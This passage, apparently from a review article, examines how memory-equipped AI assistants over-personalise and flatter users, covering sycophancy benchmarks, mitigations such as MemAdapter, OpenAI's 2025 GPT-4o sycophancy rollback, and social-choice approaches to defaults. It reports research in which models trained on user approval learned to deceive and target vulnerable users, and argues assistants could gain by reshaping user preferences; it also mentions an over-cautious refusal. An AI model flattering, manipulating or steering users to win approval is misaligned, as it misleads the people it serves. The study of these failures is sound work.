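Opinions were much easier to sway. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the community had decided they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already sycophantic without a profile, taking the user's side 67.5% of the time, and adding one increased this by 19.5%.

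### The benchmarks disagree about what counts as an error

*OP-Bench* measures repetition by how much an assistant's answers to related questions resemble one another. Someone who likes short answers with a recipe at the end might be happy to get many similar answers, but *OP-Bench* would count them as repetition. Models without any memory lose points on this measure too, so it partly reflects a model's general style.

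Wang and colleagues penalise an assistant for leaving out useful options. For each question, they combined the suggestions that models gave to many different users into a list of about 20 options, then identified which would be useful to each user. A personalised answer that recommends only the best three will score badly, even though the user may have wanted a short list. Leaving out options becomes harmful when it follows stereotypes, and the researchers found that omissions varied with users' gender, age and health.

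In another disputed case, Xiang and colleagues say that a user's favourite laptop should not outrank one with better specifications. This is right if the user asks which laptop is faster, but if they ask which one to buy, liking a particular keyboard is a good reason to prefer their favourite.

All these benchmarks use constructed users or conversations and mostly rely on language models to judge the responses. The human checks are reassuring but limited. Pulipaka and colleagues asked people to compare eight models, and the resulting ranking closely matched the automated one, which supports the order of the models more than the exact failure rates. Annotators for Wang and colleagues accepted 84% to 90% of the automated judgements in a sample of 102 cases. But for irrelevant details and sycophancy, they reviewed the AI judge's score and explanation instead of scoring the response themselves,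 which probably made agreement more likely.

### Can an assistant learn when to ignore a memory?

The simplest remedy is to retrieve fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0% to 60% reduced average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had almost stopped personalising.

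Similarity is a poor test of relevance. "I have kidney disease" doesn't look much like "What can I take for back pain?", yet the assistant needs to know it before recommending ibuprofen. The school lesson about the Great Wall closely resembles the user's question but distorts the answer. Asking a separate language model to choose the memories worked better than a strict similarity cut-off. Leakage fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed.

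A general warning in the prompt has a similar drawback. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped it choose evidence over memory when given the whole dialogue, but its performance on questions that called for personalisation fell by 13% to 21%. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered performance by an average of 10% to 28%. On *OP-Bench*, the methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20%, also lowered scores on a separate memory test by up to 8.5%.

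Telling a model to consider whether it needs the user's information before answering prevents many obvious mistakes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 22 to 81, but its score for resisting sycophancy reached only 21, compared with 55 when it had no user information. A model can stop mentioning the profile while the profile still shapes its answer, which is harder for a user to notice than an unwanted remark about their job.

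Changing what the system stores looks more promising. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted facts with a short summary of what both the user and the assistant had said.

| Method | Switched to the wrong moral answer | Correct on a memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's usual memories | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Mem0 plus a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extracting from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
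| Summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries reduced sycophancy without hurting recall, which improved slightly. However, they had no way to update old information, and Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as contradictions build up over a longer history. When the system extracted information from the assistant's messages, it often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's beliefs.

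Ning and colleagues' method, MemAdapter, controls how much each memory affects the answer, without changing how memories are stored or retrieved. It first generates different tasks in which the memory might come up and identifies what the memory could justify in each. It then uses this to write instructions for the current question, such as "use technical language, but don't treat the user's profession as evidence for a treatment". Finally, the model answers and checks that each part of the answer has a suitable source.

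MemAdapter reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy failure rate on the PersistBench questions from 76–82% to 51–59%, depending on the memory system. It also improved personalisation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-8B. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, it raised overall accuracy on the MemSyco-Bench questions with all five memory systems, but lowered accuracy on the questions that called for personalisation with three of them, from 80% to 71% in the worst case. Models that are already better at using memories may gain less from extra caution.

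MemAdapter's largest gain is also odd. With a memory system called LightMem, accuracy on the three tasks in which memory should not decide the answer rose from 32% to 89%. To reach that average, MemAdapter must have been right on at least two thirds of the questions where memory conflicts with evidence. Yet Xiang and colleagues found, in tests with Qwen3-8B, that LightMem usually retrieved the misleading memory without the evidence. MemAdapter starts after retrieval, so it can't restore missing evidence. It could still do well by rejecting whichever answer the memory supports, because in this task that answer is always wrong. Five of MemAdapter's seven developers also worked on MemSyco-Bench, so an independent test would be valuable.

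### When approval is the reward

An assistant can learn to please people without storing anything about them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

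One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that the changes, which included better use of memory, each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. The Decoder reports more firmly that memory strengthened the effect.

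A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that training combines two scores:

$$\text{reward} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{quality} + \lambda \times \text{approval}$$

An honest review of a weak business plan might score 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If $\lambda$, the weight on approval, is 0.5, the honest review earns 0.75 and the flattering one 0.70. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the honest review earns 0.72 and the flattering one 0.74. The flattering review wins once $\lambda$ passes about 0.57, so a small change in training can produce a large change in behaviour. Two changes that each raise $\lambda$ a little might look harmless separately but together push it past that point.

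OpenAI's tests with users didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI says it judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence it had added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will naturally do well on such tests. The Decoder reports that some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but the company had no specific test for excessive friendliness and went ahead because the results were positive.

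OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the error to focusing too much on short-term feedback. If people consistently rate flattery highly in the moment and regret it later, training on more ratings will only make the model better at flattery.

A model trained this way can also learn which users to flatter. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

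Here the model personalises to earn reward rather than to help the user, and this is easy to miss in averages. Even if a model manipulates every vulnerable user, 98% of its conversations will look fine. A reviewer who reads 100 conversations with randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues tried further safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by teaching the model subtler forms of manipulation. Their users were simulated, so the experiments show what training for approval can teach a model, not how often deployed chatbots behave this way.

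### When the preference itself changes

People's preferences change, but most of the methods described so far assume that they stay fixed while the assistant estimates them. Assistants make mistakes even when users tell them about a change. Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems with Qwen3-8B on conversations in which a user replaced an old preference with a new one, and the systems gave the right answer only 24% to 42% of the time. One system retrieved both the old and the new preference in almost every case, but the model still chose correctly only 24% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in tests by Ning and colleagues, answering 53% to 86% correctly before they applied MemAdapter.

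A system that records dates could handle much of this, but changes that the assistant itself causes are harder to handle. Suppose a user wants a detail level of 50, but the assistant has wrongly concluded that they want 80 and writes every response at that level. Each week, as the user gets used to longer responses, their preference moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 80. After ten weeks, they want a level of about 70. If the assistant asks them again, their honest answers will seem to confirm that it was mostly right from the start. More answers will make the estimate of 70 more precise, but they won't show that the user started at 50 or whether they are glad to have changed.

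An assistant trained for long-term approval may even have a reason to change what people like. Suppose a user likes demanding analysis, which the assistant gets right 60% of the time. Over 100 conversations, it earns 60 approvals. If it instead spends the first 20 conversations nudging the user toward light entertainment, with 40% approval, and then pleases them 95% of the time in the remaining 80, it earns 84. An assistant that considers only the next conversation has no reason to do this, because 40% is less than 60%.

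Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also from 2024. In their model, what a person wants can change over time and depends partly on what the AI does. They show that if designers assume preferences are fixed, training can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. Having the AI plan less far ahead can help, but only partly.

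When a person's preferences change, it is hard to decide whether an assistant should satisfy the old ones or the new ones. If it has to satisfy the old ones, it can't help someone who now enjoys longer explanations because they have learned more about the subject. But if it has to satisfy the new ones, it can succeed by making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for, and find that each either allows influence people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious.

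## What should be the same for everyone?

On some questions, an assistant shouldn't follow a user's preferences. The population default discussed so far is a guess about what a new user wants, and the assistant should revise it as it learns about that user. Other defaults are shared rules about facts, safety or harm to other people. A user's disagreement with one of these rules isn't a good reason for the assistant to drop it.

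### Two roles for a default

The default level of detail is 50 because that is the average, and giving one user 65 doesn't affect anyone else. The user whose four answers average 80 should therefore get 65, and 77 after 36 answers with the same average. A company that treats 50 as a rule, perhaps because it wants consistent responses, will under-personalise for this user no matter how many answers they give.

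Suppose a user believes that people can stop taking blood-pressure tablets as soon as they feel well. This is false, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. If the assistant treated the standard medical answer as a guess about the user, the shrinkage formula would move that answer halfway toward the user's view after four statements and nine tenths of the way after 36. As in the Great Wall example, the statements are evidence only of what the user believes, so giving them any weight in the medical answer would be over-personalising.

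The assistant can respond differently to different users while following the same rule. It can explain the risk in one line or ten, and if the user distrusts drug companies, it can cite research that no drug company funded. The advice itself can also depend on facts about the user. For example, the same safety rule should lead to a different suggestion for back pain if the user has kidney disease. When new trials change a medical rule, it should change for all users.

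Some safety defaults are guesses about the user. The dosage warning in the earlier example is there because the user might not be a pharmacist, so the assistant can drop it once it is sure enough that they are. But being certain that a user wants to poison a neighbour is no reason to help. A designer can tell the two cases apart by asking what would make the default wrong for a particular person. Evidence should be able to change the default if the answer is a fact about that person, but the default should stay if the person merely disagrees with it.

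### What people ask for

Participants in PRISM wrote a few sentences about how an AI should always behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed all 1,500 answers and found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it may do on request. One participant wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and another wanted an AI that never sounds human unless asked. People also listed rules that no request should change, but they disagreed about what these were. One said an AI should never refuse to discuss a topic, while another said it should never recommend anything illegal.

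Comparisons between two responses can't capture this distinction. Someone who picks the polite response may just like politeness, may think it's the right default for strangers, or may believe that an AI should never be rude to anyone. The choice is the same in each case, so a company that learns only from comparisons can't tell which of its defaults people consider rules.

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, followed by a helpful and friendly AI, at 23%. These figures count what participants thought to mention. When asked directly, most people in PRISM rated factual accuracy as important. But participants disagreed about what truthfulness means. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. A rule that an AI must be truthful would therefore have wide support,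 but people would still argue about whether the AI had followed it. For example, one participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

People who ask for truthfulness can also choose less truthful responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most mistakes. The sample is small and the models date from 2023, but a system trained on those two choices would have learned to favour responses with more errors.

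Opinions were more divided on other questions. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Each user could choose this for themselves with little effect on anyone else. Safety restrictions are harder to set separately for each user. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. One critic said a chatbot had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A rule against hateful language may be sound but still fail this user if the system doesn't account for why they want the dialogue.

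Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale didn't count how many people distinguish between defaults and requests. The survey question also invited participants to describe how an AI should adapt to different contexts, which probably prompted some of these answers. The two people who sorted a sample of the responses agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Personalisation within limits

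Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, distinguish between adapting to a user's style, remembering facts about the user, and adopting the user's values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, then propose limits at three levels:

1. Laws forbid some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide.
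2. Within the law, each company sets its own limits.
3. Users control whatever remains, such as style and reading level.

No level can override the one above it. The best argument for this arrangement is that people need to agree only on the limits, which is much easier than agreeing on one ideal assistant. A single default for everyone often rests on feedback from fewer than 100 people, so it isn't neutral. Kirk and colleagues add that people from minority communities may have to do the most work to adapt a system whose defaults suit them badly.

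The weak point is the middle level, where companies set the rules. It is usually legal to tell someone that they can stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, so the company decides whether its assistant may agree with a user who thinks so. Kirk and colleagues also expect companies to set different political limits. One might allow a far-left or far-right assistant, while another permits only centrist views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that AI companies already exercise "a form of private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and acceptable behaviour for the whole world.

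### Deciding together

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues treat a model's behaviour as a collective decision. Social choice theory studies how groups can combine conflicting preferences, and they want developers to use it to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. They expect this to produce fairer systems that more people accept, and to catch mistakes that a narrow group would miss. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the task as finding fair principles for including people's different values.

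The case for this view is strong because a developer who trains a pooled model without choosing a voting rule still ends up with the Borda count, which may be a poor rule for chatbots. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-identical options can badly distort a Borda count. Suppose 60 people prefer response A to response B and 40 prefer B, so A wins. If we add a slightly worse copy of B, the 60 rank A first, B second and the copy third, while the 40 rank B first, the copy second and A third. With two points for first place and one for second, B now beats A by 140 points to 120, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Chatbots often produce several similar responses to the same prompt, so this could easily happen.

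The main objection is that no voting rule is neutral. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same votes give a different winner under each of three voting rules. C wins the Borda count with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. If we instead remove the option with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes, C drops out and A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

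A better rule can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable requirements unless one person dictates the result. One requirement is that the group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

Voting also suits some questions better than others. It makes most sense for questions such as how much a chatbot should say about dangerous chemicals, because everyone shares the risk, and experts can estimate it but can't determine how much of it people should accept. A vote on answer length would impose the majority's taste on the user who wants 80 without benefiting anyone, and a vote on blood pressure wouldn't change how the disease works.

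Conitzer and colleagues are open to having more than one AI system. Groups with different values could have different AIs, just as people who can't agree on a restaurant can split up. But this could divide people unnecessarily, and some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody. AIs with different goals might also conflict with each other.

### Leaving it to the individual

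*AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whose values an AI should follow when people disagree. One person replied that, for now, it is fine for an ordinary AI system to serve whoever bought it. Users know their own circumstances and live with most of the results, while a common standard makes them live by someone else's values. Critics worry that a personalised AI could manipulate its users, but Gârbacea replies that a system built for the majority also manipulates people, by making them more alike.

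The buyer is often not the only person affected. The essay gives the example of a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Even people who favour individual control therefore accept some limits. Another reply to the essay proposes that AIs follow the orders of the relevant human authority, subject to international human-rights law. Gârbacea would keep standards of accuracy and safety the same for everyone and allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards.

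Gârbacea argues that the facts should be the same for every user because inaccuracy affects other people. That explains why an assistant shouldn't help spread a rumour, but it doesn't fully explain the blood-pressure case, where the user bears most of the risk. A better reason is that wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is. The user can still decide to stop the tablets, and the assistant should respect that decision without telling them it is safe.

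### When should people have to choose?

Where preferences can properly vary, a designer can set a default or make each user choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied this choice at an American company. At first, new employees had to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. The company later dropped this requirement, so employees who did nothing stayed out. Enrolment soon after hiring was 28 percentage points higher when people had to choose. Within three months, employees who had to choose were saving at rates that took up to 30 months to reach under the later system. The company changed other features of the plan when it dropped the requirement, but these changes probably made joining more attractive, so the true effect of requiring a choice may be larger.

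Defaults are powerful because people tend to keep them. Carroll and colleagues cite research on savings plans with automatic enrolment, in which about three quarters of participants initially kept both the default savings rate and the default investments. An assistant that treats a user's silence as satisfaction will therefore under-personalise.

For a single choice that people can't revisit, a common default is better than making everyone choose when

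$$\text{variance in what people want} < \text{error in their own choices} + \text{cost of choosing}$$

In the detail example, the variance is 100, which is also the default's expected error. A single answer has an error of 400, so the default is better even if answering takes no effort. Now suppose that users pick from sample drafts, which reduces the error to 25, and that the effort of each choice is equivalent to 5 units of error. Making them choose is then better than the default, because the total is 30 instead of 100.

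Whether to ask the user also depends on how much evidence the assistant already has about them. After four answers, the expected error of a personalised default is 50, so it is still worth asking the user to pick a draft. After 36 answers, the error is only 10, and the assistant should use the default without asking. Carroll and colleagues note that their results also hold for personalised defaults based on noisy information. The comparison then depends on how much people who share the same default still differ.

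In the full model, people can also change the default later, or keep putting it off. Someone close to the default loses little by staying there, and someone far from it changes it at once. People in between can lose the most, because the default is never bad enough to make them act. If the default is 50, a user who wants 65 might tolerate it for years, while one who wants 95 changes it on the first day.

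In this model, making people choose works best when they differ a lot and tend to procrastinate. A default in the middle works best when people are similar and don't procrastinate much. If they differ a lot but procrastinate little, the best default may be near one end of the range, because the people it suits worst will change it immediately. Carroll and colleagues add, outside the model, that defaults have an advantage when the designer knows more about the subject than the people choosing, as with retirement savings.

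*Deciding by Default* (Sunstein, 2013) similarly weighs the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors. Using the same default for everyone has the advantage in complex and unfamiliar areas. Active choice may be best where people like to choose, differ in relevant ways and can learn something important by choosing. Personalised defaults can avoid many of the errors of a shared default without making people decide everything themselves. However, *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) reports that most people reject "predictive shopping", which relies on data about their past choices, and prefer to choose for themselves.

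According to RegBlog's account of a talk by Sunstein, personalised defaults tend to be the best option if their designers are informed, capable and trustworthy. A company may know a lot about its users and still not be trustworthy. Kirk and colleagues warn that AI companies could profit from users' dependence, much as social media companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer. Such a company might set a default that keeps people talking to its AI, and most users would probably never change it.

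Personalised defaults also require a lot of private information. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules* reports Sunstein's suggestion that people choose their own privacy settings, with no default. A chatbot could do this by asking new users, before it stores anything about them, whether it may remember their conversations.
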